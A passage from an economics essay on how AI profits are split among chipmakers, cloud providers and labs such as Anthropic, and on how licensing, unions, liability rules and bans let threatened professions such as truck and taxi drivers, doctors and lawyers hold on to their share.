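| Nvidia: revenue | 96.2 | 115.8 |
| Nvidia: operating profit | 63.7 | 77.5 |

Nvidia's quarters end almost a month after Anthropic's, but they are close enough to compare. According to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026), chips and other equipment make up around 80% of a data centre's cost. If a cloud provider spent 80% of a lab's 58 cents on Nvidia equipment, Nvidia would receive 46 cents and make about 31 cents of operating profit. Nvidia's actual share of Anthropic's dollar is probably much smaller, because Anthropic also uses chips designed by Google and Amazon, and the 58 cents also pay for electricity and the cloud provider's profit.

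Nvidia does not make its own chips. Most of its 25 cents of production costs goes to other companies, including memory makers and TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of its most advanced chips. In *AI Value Capture* (May 2026), Nishball, Patel and Cheang expected demand for one of TSMC's most advanced production lines to exceed its capacity in the second half of the year, although TSMC had not raised its prices much. The three call this a strategic error, but charging all it can in a shortage would also give TSMC's customers a reason to pay for a rival's factory.

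Memory makers raised their prices sixfold in the year to May 2026, by the same estimates, while factories ran above 90% of capacity. Nvidia paid about 8 dollars a gigabyte for one kind of memory in early 2026, and Nishball and colleagues thought the price could pass 13 dollars by the end of the year. This may be one reason Nvidia expects to keep less of each dollar of revenue. secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026) reports that Nvidia forecasts revenue of 130 billion dollars for the next quarter and a gross margin of 71% to 72%, down from almost 75%. At that revenue, each percentage point of margin is worth 1.3 billion dollars.

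Buildings, land and power connections cost much less than the equipment, but they can delay a project. Real-estate companies build most of the buildings and lease them to cloud providers. When power became the main bottleneck in 2024, shares in the electricity company Vistra rose 265% and those in the turbine maker GE Vernova rose 146%. Share prices reflect what investors expect a company to earn, so these rises are weaker evidence than Nvidia's accounts.

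### How the split has moved since 2023

Nvidia's profit was 4.4 billion dollars in the fiscal year that ended in January 2023, soon after ChatGPT appeared. By November 2025 its profit over the latest four quarters was 86.6 billion. It now earns about fifteen times as much in one quarter as it did in that entire fiscal year.

According to Nishball and colleagues, infrastructure companies captured nearly all the profit from 2023 until the end of 2025, first in chips, then also in power and memory, while labs sold AI at poor margins. Then AI agents became good enough to do hours of office work, and businesses were willing to pay much more. At the same time, newer chips and better software lowered the labs' costs by letting them produce far more answers per chip. In November 2025 Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by two thirds, yet Nishball and colleagues estimate that its gross margin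 on serving customers rose from 38% to over 70% within months.

Nvidia passed on to buyers much of the improvement in its hardware in this period. Its latest system, Rubin, costs about $38.1 per watt of capacity, up from $37.4 for the previous one, but delivers more than twice the computing per watt. Buyers therefore pay roughly half as much for the same amount of computing. Nishball and colleagues think Nvidia could have charged more, and note that competition authorities pay more attention to its processor prices than to its memory prices.

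Nishball and colleagues concluded that the labs were now capturing all the value, which was too strong a claim even in May. They work for SemiAnalysis, a research company that sells forecasts to investors and was spending on Claude at a rate of up to 11 million dollars a year, so they saw the labs' products at their most valuable. Anthropic's later results show how easily the balance can shift back. Its revenue per dollar of compute rose from less than 70 cents at the end of 2025 to 2.08 dollars in the second quarter of 2026, then fell to 1.72 dollars in the third. Between those two quarters, revenue grew by 5.4 billion dollars and compute costs by 4.3 billion, so about 80 cents of each extra dollar of revenue went to compute.

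According to the amended filing described in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the quarter's loss came mainly from the donation programme and 5.0 billion dollars of compute under short-term commitments. That compute cost significantly more than the same capacity under long contracts. If the premium was 25%, Anthropic paid 1 billion dollars extra for it. Customers gained less than that from Anthropic's price cuts and discounts, which lowered its revenue by about 600 million dollars.

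Rental prices for older chips also rose. The one-year price of an H100, an Nvidia chip two generations behind Rubin, rose 40% from its low in October 2025. Equipment normally gets cheaper as better models replace it, so this rise is a good sign that capacity itself was scarce.

### What favours a few large firms

Training a model costs the same whether a thousand people use it or a billion. If the 70% margin on serving customers still held in the third quarter, Anthropic spent about 30 cents of each dollar of revenue on compute for paying customers and another 28 cents on compute for training, research and other uses. A lab with a tenth of Anthropic's revenue would have to spend $2.80 of every dollar it took in to match the spending on training, research and other uses. Investors may cover that for a few years if they expect the lab to catch up.

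A bigger market does not necessarily support more labs. If training a competitive model cost a fixed $2 billion a year, and customers together paid $12 billion a year more than the cost of serving them, six labs could survive. But a lab that spends $4 billion may get a better model and take the others' customers. If all the labs raise their spending to match, the same market supports only three.

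Having to reserve compute years ahead raises the cost of entry further. Anthropic has signed commitments worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. Sacra reports that Anthropic expects to incur about half of this before 2031 and most of the rest by 2045. AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports that $70 billion is due within twelve months, slightly more than four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. Long contracts get a lab cheaper capacity than a newcomer can find at short notice. They also protect cloud providers, which still collect if demand disappoints. Tully counted seven contracts worth $630 billion in the first version of the filing, and Anthropic could not cancel 70% of them by value. Williams (2026) estimates in *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* that Anthropic's annual revenue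 has to reach hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup the spending.

User data could favour the leader too. People correct an AI system's mistakes, accept some of its suggestions and reject others, and a lab can use this feedback to improve the next model. Zhang and Zhang build a formal model of the process. A lab adds to its model's ability by combining compute, C, with data, D:

new capability = A[αC^ρ + (1 − α)D^ρ]^(γ/ρ).

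Here A is the lab's skill at research, α is the weight on compute, and ρ and γ control how the two inputs combine. Zhang and Zhang set ρ at −0.2, which makes it hard to replace one input with the other. With equal weights and γ at 1, doubling compute alone raises the result by only 40%, while doubling both inputs doubles it. They set γ above 1, so in their model doubling both inputs more than doubles the result, which favors labs that have more of both.

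Whether it keeps pulling ahead depends on how quickly data goes stale. A simplified version with two labs shows why. Users generate N units of feedback a year between them. If one lab has x more units of useful data than the other, it attracts a share of users equal to ½ + kx, where k measures how readily users move to the better model. Data loses value at a rate δ a year. Each year the leader collects 2kNx more feedback than its rival, while the wear on its extra data costs it δx. The gap therefore changes at the rate

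(2kN − δ)x.

Suppose N is 100 and data loses value at 50% a year. If k is 0.002, the gap shrinks by 10% a year and the labs end up equal. If k is 0.003, the gap grows by 10% a year until one lab has every user. Zhang and Zhang's full model has the same kind of threshold, beyond which a market of similar firms becomes unstable and one firm takes the whole market, even without unfair tactics.

Their simulation confirms that the threshold exists in the model, but does not show which side of it real labs are on. So far the market has not looked like the runaway case. Many companies use both OpenAI and Anthropic and move work between them as each releases a better model, according to Sacra. In one week of August 2026, an inexpensive OpenAI model ranked third by use on OpenRouter, and Anthropic's Opus 5 ranked ninth. In Zhang and Zhang's model, customers care how an AI model compares with its rivals,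 so each new release lowers the value of every older one, including the leader's. This would explain some of what has happened in the market.

Distribution may matter more than data. Google can put its Gemini models into its search engine, office software, phones and browser, and it designs the chips they run on. Anthropic has to reach many business customers through its competitors. *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue flows through marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Businesses find this convenient because they already have accounts there, but a cloud provider could one day favour its own models or ask for a larger commission.

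Athey and Scott Morton (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare*, find concentration at several stages, from chips to distribution, and examine how a dominant AI supplier would affect the firms that depend on it. The supplier can charge a fee for each use, which raises prices for the final customer, and a fixed fee for access, which reduces the number of firms that can afford to compete. Suppose each application firm has fixed costs of $1 million and sells at 25% above its running costs, so a fifth of its revenue is left to cover fixed costs. Each firm then needs $5 million in sales to break even, and a $500 million market supports 100 firms. If the supplier adds an access fee of $1 million, each firm needs $10 million in sales, and the same market supports only 50.

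A regulator who caps only one fee achieves little in this model, because the supplier raises the other. The model has a single foreign monopolist, very unlike the present market, where several labs compete. But it describes what application firms risk if the number of labs falls. Access fees would be harder to notice than high prices, because they do harm by keeping some firms from ever opening.

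### What keeps the market open

The chip shortage that makes it expensive to start a lab also protects existing labs. If Anthropic had the best model and unlimited compute, it could serve nearly everyone. Because its compute is limited, customers who cannot get enough of its model go elsewhere, as in the example of the ten law firms. This keeps rivals in business and lets several labs charge high prices until more chips arrive, when price competition should intensify.

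Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, put a more lasting limit on what the labs can charge. The Chinese lab Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, and American hosting companies sell access to it without sending customers' data abroad. Cursor built one of its own models on an earlier version of Kimi, so it depends less on Anthropic. In May 2026, Moonshot's model at the time cost $0.95 per million tokens (words or pieces of words) of input and $4 per million of output, compared with $5 and $25 for Anthropic's Opus.

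Such a large gap does not show whether open models hold prices down. Nishball and colleagues thought open models had very little effect, because they were noticeably worse at real work. That fits the heavy use of closed models on OpenRouter despite their higher prices. By November, though, Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cost 4 and 20 dollars, a modest cut, and Nolan suggests that rivals' price reductions may explain Anthropic's discounts. Open models should push prices down first for routine work such as standard lease checks, where a somewhat weaker model may be good enough.

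Rivals can also learn from a leading model through distillation, which means training a new model on a stronger one's answers. At the list price of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, 50 dollars per million units of output, 100 billion units would cost 5 million dollars, far less than it costs to work out how to build such a model. The rival still needs compute to train and run its own model, so distillation weakens the labs' hold on their discoveries but not the chip designer's position. It probably shifts rent from the labs towards the chip designer.

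*The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyzes when a newcomer can win customers from an established lab. In the first of two periods, the established lab sets its fee and decides how much to publish about its model, such as tools, documentation or the model itself. An application firm adapts the model and learns its quirks in the process. In the second period, a new lab arrives and the firm chooses between the two. Publishing more makes the established lab's model easier to adapt, but some of the published material also helps the firm adapt the newcomer's model.

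Suppose an application firm spends 10 million dollars adapting the established lab's model the first time. Adapting the newcomer's model would cost 9 million if the established lab had published almost nothing, 6 million if it had published a moderate amount and 4 million if it had published everything. If a year's experience cuts the cost of adapting the established model again to 8 million, the firm stays only if the lab published almost nothing. If experience cuts that cost to 5 million, the lab can publish a moderate amount without losing the customer.

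Xu and colleagues find that the lab's best strategy changes as this learning gets stronger. When learning is weak, the lab publishes everything, charges a high fee while it can, and lets the newcomer take the customer later. With moderate learning, it keeps the high fee but publishes less. With strong learning, it cuts its fee so that customers use the model heavily and become attached to it, and it can then publish more. Customers get a low price now, but the newcomer is shut out.

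A law that forces the lab to publish everything can backfire here. The lab can no longer hold the customer, so it has no reason to keep its fee low and raises it at once. The problem can disappear if application firms can take their experience with them when they switch. On this economic model, a regulator who wants entry should first check whether test sets, instructions and connections to other software work with more than one lab's AI model. The data on switching suggest that much of this experience already transfers, though companies that shift some work between two labs might find it harder to leave one entirely.

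### Suppliers that are also owners

Companies at different stages of the AI industry compete less sharply than they appear to, because they own parts of one another. Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Nvidia all hold stakes in AI labs that they also supply. Google, for example, has invested in Anthropic and is one of its largest suppliers, with hosting commitments of at least $121.3 billion. It also sells Anthropic's Claude to its cloud customers alongside its own model, Gemini.

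Suppose a cloud provider owns 10% of a lab. If it charges the lab $100 more for compute, it gains $100 and loses $10 through its shares, so it still wants a high price. If its own model takes a customer worth $100 of profit from the lab, it again gains $100 and loses $10, so it competes slightly less hard than a company with no stake. At 10% these effects are small. More importantly, the provider does well whichever model wins, so the lab's success does not displace it.

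Nvidia also funds companies that buy its chips. It takes part in AI investments, financing deals and partnerships worth more than 750 billion dollars, according to PitchBook figures in Axios' *Nvidia almighty*. Under a plan announced with OpenAI in September 2025, Nvidia would invest 10 billion dollars at each stage of a building programme and OpenAI would find another 40 billion. About 30 billion of that 50 billion would return to Nvidia in chip sales. At Nvidia's current operating margin, those sales would bring about 20 billion of operating profit, twice its investment. Nvidia also owned over 6% of CoreWeave in 2025 and had agreed to buy up to 6.3 billion dollars of computing capacity that CoreWeave could not sell.

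Critics call this circular, because part of the demand for Nvidia's chips depends on Nvidia's money. Jensen Huang, who led the company until the autumn of 2026, told CNBC in August that the risk was low. Tully distinguishes these deals from those of the 1990s telecom boom, when equipment makers lent to customers who piled up gear nobody needed. The comparison would fit better if labs could not use all the capacity they have reserved. Nvidia's profit and the value of its investments would then fall together, so the present figures may overstate how much of the gain it will keep.

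Companies are also directly entering one another's stages of the supply chain. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI are all designing chips. Anthropic, which has its own small chip team, has begun to buy chips for dedicated data centres instead of renting everything. Nvidia is spending billions on open models and has agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, for a reported 13 billion dollars. A chip designer gains when models are cheap, since people then use them more. In Zhang and Zhang's economic model, lower prices lead developers to build agents that take more steps, and total spending on compute rises.

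### Whether new firms are winning

A company without a position in the market before AI can become one of the largest in the world. Anthropic, founded in 2021, began trading in 2026 as a $1.5 trillion company after the biggest share offering on record (AP, *Anthropic begins trading as a $1.5 trillion company*, 2026). The number of customers paying it over $100,000 a year rose from 950 to 11,900 in the year to September 2026. Much of that money might otherwise have gone to established software and services companies.

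However, the valuation depends on profits that investors expect in the future. If a mature company is valued at 20 times its annual profit, Anthropic would have to earn $75 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion. In the first nine months of 2026, it made an operating loss of $1.3 billion. Nordhaus's work on the 1990s share bubble is a reason for caution.

Revenue among new firms also appears to be concentrated in very few companies. Anthropic took in about 20 billion dollars in the year to June 2026, or 18% of Azhar's estimate of that year's spending on generative AI outside China. The share is approximate because the two figures may count sales through cloud marketplaces differently, but it is large for a single company that had revenue of only 1.2 billion dollars in the first half of 2025.

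Starting something small is much easier. By August 2026 people had published more than 150,000 adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to a Hugging Face count cited by Xu and colleagues. Many of these are hobby projects or experiments, so the count is evidence that adapting a model is cheap, not that thousands of new businesses are making money. Applications can be built quickly, which makes entry easy and profits fragile. A start-up that can build a lease-checking product in a month can expect competitors to do the same, and the lab that supplies its model may be one of them.

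Spending on AI is uneven across the firms that use it. Anthropic's 11,900 large customers supplied 74% of its revenue over the year to September 2026, or about 2.2 million dollars each. Its roughly 40 million other customers paid about 230 dollars each. Some large customers are application firms that resell the model to small businesses, so actual use is more evenly spread than the payments. Still, heavy users may gain an advantage over their competitors. SemiAnalysis spends about 30% as much on AI as on staff, and Nishball and colleagues credit this spending with winning the firm market share.

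The wider evidence is mixed on whether AI helps big firms grow at the expense of small ones. The high margins of the deepest adopters and the lack of clear productivity gains in the smallest firms are both consistent with this, but the growth of midsize law firms points the other way. Because any firm can rent AI by the task, a small practice no longer needs a large junior staff to take on a large job. It still can't rent a well-known name, years of client records or a licence that way.

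## How threatened professions and workers hold on to their share

A two-person law office can rent as much AI as it needs, but someone in it still has to hold a licence. Professions and workers whose tasks AI can do already have protections like this and can ask for more. A law can reserve the work for licence holders, require a person to sign or supervise it, or ban AI from it. A liability rule can raise the cost of using AI, and a union contract can limit what an employer automates. Officials can take years to issue a permit. Customers pay for most of these protections, but the protections vary widely in how much of the saving from AI they allow and how long they last.

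### Licences

*Analyzing Occupational Licensing Across Nations* (Hartley and Kleiner, 2026) combines surveys from 44 countries, including new ones in Argentina, India, Mexico and South Africa. In the typical country, about 25% of workers hold a government licence that their job requires. The share ranges from 14% in Denmark to 42.5% in India. Licensed workers earn 6 to 19% more than comparable unlicensed workers, depending on how they are compared.

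Part of that premium may be a return on skill that the surveys do not record. If all of it were rent, a quarter of the workforce would be collecting between 1.5% and 4.5% of all wages at the expense of customers, who would pay higher prices, and of people who want to do the work but cannot.

Hartley and Kleiner also found more licensing in countries with lower output per person and weaker government, but they do not claim that licensing caused either. A poor country may license more trades in the hope of improving them. The surveys rely on workers' own reports and leave out the informal economy, which is a serious gap for India.

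The best evidence on where occupational licences come from is American. In *The Origins and Evolution of Occupational Licensing in the United States*, Carollo, Hicks and colleagues (2025, revised June 2026) recorded when states began to regulate more than 250 occupations between 1870 and 2020. They also collected the founding dates of 411 state associations for nine professions, including accountants, nurses and pharmacists. Within five years of an association's founding, a state was about 20 percentage points more likely to regulate that profession than a state without one.

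The two groups of states had been on similar paths before the associations were founded, which is a good reason to think the associations brought about the laws. But people often founded associations to win such laws. Maryland's nurses organised in 1903, and in 1906 their association described state registration as the main early work of nearly all such societies. The 20 points therefore measure the effect of an organised campaign more than that of having an association. Civil engineers' national society at first opposed licensing, and the founding of their state associations made no visible difference to whether states adopted it.

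Competition also prompted regulation. Carollo and colleagues predicted how many European immigrants would enter each trade in each state before 1940, based on where earlier migrants from the same country had settled and what work they did. One extra predicted immigrant per native worker over five years raised the chance of regulation by 11%, a modest response to a very large inflow. The laws seem to have kept some immigrants out, since the predictions matched actual arrivals less well once a state had regulated the trade. AI that can do most of a profession's routine work would bring more new competition than any group of migrants in these data.

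The same paper has evidence for the public-interest explanation. States were more likely to license jobs where a mistake can do serious harm, and they licensed those jobs earlier. Over time licensing spread to less risky work. Carollo and colleagues also retell a story from 1952, possibly invented, in which the spokesman for a trade's delegates told a governor that they were interested both in protecting the public and in creating a monopoly.

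States almost never repeal a licensing law once they have passed it. They permanently repealed fewer than 5% of the policies in the data, and legislators voted for only a fraction of those repeals. The rest came from court rulings or built-in expiry dates. Licences for horseshoers and watchmakers ended after the trades had practically disappeared. Milder rules, such as registration, tended to get stricter, and more than half eventually became full licences.

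### Signatures and safety drivers

Licensing on its own restricts only people, so to cover AI a legislature has to require a licensed person to review or supervise the machine's work. In the lease example, clients still kept 30 of the 90 dollars saved on each task under this rule, because the reviewer spent far less time than a lawyer doing the check by hand. If supervision took as long as the work itself, clients would save nothing.

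Suppose a truck costs 2.20 dollars a mile to run, including 90 cents for the driver, and a system that can replace the driver costs 30 cents a mile. With the system and no driver, the truck costs 1.60 dollars a mile. If the law still requires a driver behind the wheel, it costs 2.50, and no haulier would buy the system except to test it. If one person may watch ten trucks from an office, it costs 1.69. Few voters will ever hear about the number of trucks allowed per supervisor, but whoever sets it decides how much of the saving reaches customers.

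Some labour groups and politicians have sought an expensive form of protection, a requirement that self-driving vehicles carry a human operator. In January 2023 more than 100 members of the Teamsters, the main American truck drivers' union, joined a California legislator to announce a bill requiring a human driver in every self-driving semi-truck. Fortune (2023) noted that they spoke mostly about safety, which would appeal to other drivers. In Boston, councillors proposed an ordinance that would keep driverless taxis out until the city had studied the effect on ride-hailing drivers' jobs, and would then require a human operator in every car, Bloomberg Government reported in October 2025. One councillor told a hearing that the main concern was "the loss of jobs and livelihoods", according to Understanding AI's *Unions want to ban driverless taxis*.

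A supervision rule can also be temporary. NEFI's *Teamsters Sue To Clock California Autonomous Vehicles Rules For Heavy Duty Trucks* (2026) outlines California's rules for heavy trucks, which require a manufacturer to test with a safety driver before it may test without one. The drivers have work only while the company is proving its system. The Boston proposal, by contrast, set no point at which the operator could leave the car.

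### Bans, contracts and liability

California banned driverless vehicles over 10,000 pounds for about a decade, until April 2026. The ban benefited truck drivers at the expense of people who buy goods carried by truck. Companies still developed the technology in other states. Illinois has barred AI systems from providing therapy since 2025, though therapists may use them for paperwork.

A ban on AI by one state protects local work such as driving and therapy fairly well, but it gives little protection to work that can be done remotely. If one state forbade AI lease checks, a client there could send the lease to a firm in the next state.

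Union contracts cover fewer people than the statutes that protect professions, and they expire. Dockworkers on the American East and Gulf coasts signed one in 2025 that limits automation at the ports and raises wages by 62% over six years. Shipping lines pay for this at first and later pass the cost on to importers' customers. In 2030 the union will have to win the limits again, perhaps by accepting a smaller raise. Employers can then offer workers money to give up the limits, which they can't do with a profession protected by statute.

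Liability works differently, because its cost depends on how well the machine performs. Suppose crashes cost human-driven taxis 10 cents a mile and a driverless system crashes a fifth as often. If each operator pays for the harm it causes, the driverless company pays 2 cents a mile and can undercut the taxis by 8 cents. The rule keeps out an unsafe system without a ban and adds little to the cost of a safe one. Legislators could still bias the rule against machines, for example by presuming that the machine was at fault. If that made the company pay for 50% more crashes, its cost would rise by only one cent a mile.

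Liability is harder to settle for written work. If an AI system drafts a bad contract, the person who typed the request, the software firm and the AI lab might each be responsible. Until courts decide, careful firms may keep assigning a lawyer to every document, even if no law requires it.

### Driverless cars and trucks

All of these tools have come up in the dispute over driverless vehicles. Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, carries passengers in some American cities, but other places have kept it out.

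In Massachusetts, Governor Maura Healey's administration considered a clause in an economic development bill that would have let driverless-car companies such as Waymo operate. Eric Paley, the state's economic development secretary, raised the clause with union leaders in April and May 2026. They objected that driverless vehicles would eliminate union jobs and could spread to trucking and public transport (Bennett 2026, *Maura Healey drops driverless-car plan after labor pushback*). The bill went ahead without the clause, and neither legislative chamber added it.

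*Thousands of Angry Drivers Forced Massachusetts to Abandon Permit for Driverless Cars* (Wilkins, 2026) gives much of the credit to the App Drivers Union, the first American union of ride-hailing drivers, which represents over 70,000 people. Massachusetts voters gave these drivers the right to organise only in 2024, so the union won its fight within about two years, much as the young professional associations did a century ago.

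Olson's theory would have favoured Waymo, a single company with a large stake and plenty of money, over 70,000 opponents who each had much less to lose. But the drivers were already organised, and they vote. The riders who would have gained had no service to defend yet. Public opinion may have mattered too. The Massachusetts political newsletter MASSterList reported a poll in which three quarters of voters opposed driverless vehicles, with safety a top concern. A coalition of unions paid for the poll, so the exact figure warrants some caution.

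New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, dropped a similar plan in February 2026 that would have allowed tests outside New York City. Taxi drivers, labour groups and some legislators objected to it, according to Newsday. A bill in Illinois has also stalled.

The District of Columbia tried to win drivers over with a package. Charles Allen, who chairs the council's transport committee, published a revised bill on 10 November 2026, after a ten-hour hearing in July. Rogers (2026), in *DC Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes its terms:

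- Each operator could run at most 200 cars, and all operators together 800.
- Ride-hailing drivers, and contractors who maintain the cars, would gain the right to bargain collectively.
- A city agency could limit remote operators' hours and set how many cars each may watch.
- Companies would pay 7.5 cents a mile, half the fee in the first version. After the city's own costs, a quarter of the revenue would go to retraining displaced drivers for three years.
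- The operator would count as the driver in a crash, and the law would presume the system was in control if it had been on in the previous 30 seconds.

The committee killed the bill two days later (Bash 2026, *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*). *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee* (Collins 2026) describes a debate about lost jobs and public safety.

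The bill offered drivers little money. If 800 cars each drove 50,000 miles a year, the mileage fee would raise 3 million dollars, and at most 750,000 of that would go to retraining. Over three years, that comes to 225 dollars for each of 10,000 drivers. The right to organise was worth much more to them because of how the bill treated the cap on cars. The first version let the transport department raise the cap, but the revised one required a new law, and by the time the council debated it, the drivers would have had a union to oppose it. A city may have good reasons to give workers a voice, but in this case doing so would also have made the 800-car cap hard to raise.

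California's truck drivers have had more trouble, mainly, it seems, because of who makes the decision. Fortune observed in 2023 that unions had far more influence in the state legislature, where they give generously to campaigns, than with the officials who write vehicle rules. The legislature passed the bill requiring a human driver, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, then vetoed another in 2024.

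The Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) meanwhile began drafting rules in 2021 to allow driverless trucks and adopted them on 28 April 2026, according to FreightWaves' *Teamsters suit tests California's driverless truck rules*. California had been the only state to prohibit heavy driverless vehicles, partly because unions objected, DiFeliciantonio (2026) writes in *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules*. The prohibition stayed in place during the five years of drafting, which protected drivers' jobs without anyone having to win a vote.

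On 5 August the union's California branch sued on procedural grounds to undo the rules. State agencies have to publish a full economic study when a rule's costs or benefits exceed 50 million dollars in a year. The DMV estimated the cost at 5.8 million and said that no jobs would be lost. Riquelmy reports in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks* that the union estimates the direct cost at almost 288 million in the first year, and the total at 576 million with indirect effects.

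The union's estimate includes the money that truck companies would invest in buildings, vehicles, test drivers and technicians in California. On this reading of the law, the more investment a rule attracts, the easier it is to challenge. The DMV's claim about jobs is also hard to accept, since companies buy these systems largely to save on drivers. But the union's figure of 200,000 jobs, or up to 400,000 as reported in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks* (Bonk 2026), refers to what might happen eventually and has little bearing on the first year.

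The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, grants in *Teamsters built union on innovation but now they're suing to stop it* (2026) that the union may be right about the procedure but objects that it wants the rules repealed and has not asked for the missing study. According to Riquelmy, however, the union also wants the court to declare the rules "major", which would require the study. If the union wins, the DMV could do the study and adopt the rules again. Whether it would do so depends on the next governor. Teamsters (2026) says that Xavier Becerra, as a candidate, committed to reversing the rules.

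The suit has not stopped the trucks so far. Days after the union filed it, the DMV gave its first permits to two companies, Aurora and Kodiak, and Kodiak put a handful of trucks on the road near its office. Popa (2026) notes in *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing* that a safety driver has to stay behind the wheel.

Driverless services operate where opponents would have to change the law to stop them. Texas barred its cities from regulating driverless vehicles in 2017, and Aurora began driverless freight runs there in 2025. A Waymo official told Massachusetts legislators that 25 states had passed laws like the one the company wanted, according to the Worcester Business Journal. In California, state regulators license driverless taxis, so city governments and unions cannot block them directly. Petrow-Cohen's *California's Teamsters call for Waymo ban* reports that the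 union asked one of those regulators in February to suspend Waymo's licence after a car struck a child near a school, but Waymo was still operating in the summer. In Massachusetts, New York and Washington, the law has to change before a company can start, so opponents have only had to block that change.

Party control matters too. Carollo and colleagues found that between 1980 and 2020, states under full Democratic control were about a sixth more likely to regulate a new occupation in a given year, and states under full Republican control were about a quarter less likely. The places that turned down driverless taxis in 2026 all lean Democratic, and some of their politicians rely on unions for campaign money and volunteers.

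Ride-hailing drivers were once the newcomers, working for Uber and Lyft without taxi permits and without waiting for the law to change. By the time regulators acted, the companies had millions of customers who would have been angry to lose the service. In New York, a taxi permit, or medallion, sold for more than $1 million in 2014 and for under $200,000 a few years later. The loss fell on owners who had borrowed to buy when prices were highest. Taxi drivers went on hunger strike in 2021, and the city agreed to guarantee smaller loans.

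A columnist for MASSterList recalls that Boston's cabs gave customers little reason to stay loyal, and that their card machines worked only when riders insisted they had no cash. However good their service, driverless-taxi companies can't win customers before officials act, as Uber did, because officials would notice a few hundred cars with no drivers.

### Doctors and lawyers

In medicine, the profession controls who may practise and strongly influences how. American medical schools offered 34% more first-year places in 2025 than in 1980, while the population grew by 50% and the number of people over 64 by 140%. There were 2.3 applicants for each place. The country has 2.7 practising doctors per 1,000 people, against an average of 3.8 in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Conversable Economist, which cites these figures from a 2026 review, takes them as a sign that regulation has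 held down supply as well as protecting quality. A shortage of doctors makes AI more valuable to patients, but it also raises doctors' incomes, so they have more to defend.

Telemedicine shows how such a defence can partly give way. In Marketplace's *AI pressures professions to accept artificial expertise* (2025), Rebecca Haw Allensworth, a law professor who wrote a book on licensing boards, explains that medical boards resisted telemedicine for years, until demand during the Covid pandemic grew so great that they could no longer say it was unsafe or impractical. The boards relaxed their rules, but a doctor still needs a licence in the state where the patient is, even though the illness is the same in any state. If states come to treat medical advice from an AI system as the practice of medicine, its maker could also face fifty sets of state rules.

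Allensworth blames the boards' membership more than greed. Most members belong to the profession they regulate, and they know a lot about the work but little about how their rules affect the market. In Tennessee, for example, which until recently licensed alarm installers, a programmer built an AI system that recognised faces and sold it to schools and hospitals to keep out known sex offenders. The alarm board decided that this was close enough to installing alarms to require a licence. Getting one would have taken months, a delay that can hurt a start-up as much as a ban, and the programmer says that competitors caught up in the meantime.

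A bar association can order an unlicensed person to stop drafting contracts for others, because that is the practice of law. But people may write their own contracts, an exception that medicine and driving mostly lack, and they can now ask ChatGPT to do most of the work. Allensworth points out that the bar would struggle even to decide whom to sue. She expects lawyers to resist and then lose, as courts and regulators accept that much routine drafting does not need a lawyer.

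That prediction fits the rise in people representing themselves in federal courts. Licensing rules restrict who can sell a service, but customers can still do the work themselves. Lawyers will therefore probably lose simple contracts and routine letters first, and keep work where another party insists on a lawyer, such as a bank that will lend only if one has approved the papers. Truck drivers are protected in a different way, because households cannot haul their own goods from the port.

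### Safety or income

Supporters of these rules have some strong arguments. Machines make mistakes, including some a person wouldn't make, and a company that wants to launch a product has reasons to play them down. Workers who trained for years under one set of rules have a fair claim to help when the rules change. Francine Berman, a data scientist at the University of Massachusetts Amherst whom Bennett quotes, warns that AI can "eat a hole" in the way workers develop, because it does the jobs in which beginners learn. If the beginners disappear, no one will be competent to review the machines in twenty years, so a rule that keeps some people in the work might be useful later.

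Opponents of delay argue that it also leads to deaths. Paley, the Massachusetts official, cited Waymo's data on serious crashes and compared driverless cars to a vaccine. At a panel reported by Agency Checklists (2026), Paley asked whether anyone would withhold an injection that could keep 80% of people out of emergency rooms in order to protect emergency-room workers. The comparison is strong if the data are right, but Waymo collected them. A few months later, Paley's administration dropped the plan.

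Almost everyone in these disputes mentions safety, so a rule's details are again a better guide to its purpose than its supporters' words. Outsiders can also check whether the rule is tied to AI's performance, since a safety rule should refer to errors and relax when the machine makes few enough of them. The table applies this test to some of the rules above.

| Rule | Depends on measured errors? | When does it relax? | Who gains while it lasts? |
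|---|---|---|---|
| Human operator in every Boston taxi (proposed) | No, it asks for a study of jobs | No date or condition | Operators and existing drivers |
| California's stages for testing trucks | Partly | When the company moves to the next stage | Test drivers, other road users |
| Washington's cap of 800 cars (failed) | No | When the council passes a new law | Existing drivers |
| Washington's liability rule (failed) | Yes, through the cost of crashes | Cost falls as crashes fall | People hurt in crashes |
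| Doctor's licence in the patient's state | No | No date or condition | Doctors in that state |
| Dockworkers' limits on automation | No | 2030, unless renewed | Dockworkers |

A rule can fail this test and still be justified. The dockworkers' contract openly protects income, and employers agreed to it. A cap on cars may also be a sensible precaution when nobody knows how a fleet will behave in a new city. The first version of Washington's bill would have passed the test more easily, because officials could have raised the cap as evidence came in.

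A regulator could also check whether human review is still worthwhile by asking reviewers to log each change they make, which a profession confident in its reviewers should welcome. In the lease example, the review takes 20 dollars of a person's time. If an error that reaches the client costs 5,000 dollars, the review is worth doing as long as it catches at least one error in every 250 leases. If it catches only one in every 1,000 leases, it prevents 5 dollars of harm per lease for 20 dollars of work.

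Measuring error rates can take a long time when errors are rare. About 1.2 people die on American roads for every 100 million miles driven, so a driverless fleet with no deaths would need to cover about 250 million miles to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was lower. Injuries are more common, so a legislature that really wanted to know whether driverless cars were safer could base its rule on injury rates and get an answer much sooner. Requiring proof about deaths would sound more cautious, but it would also keep small fleets waiting for years.

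### Whether AI will weaken the lobbies

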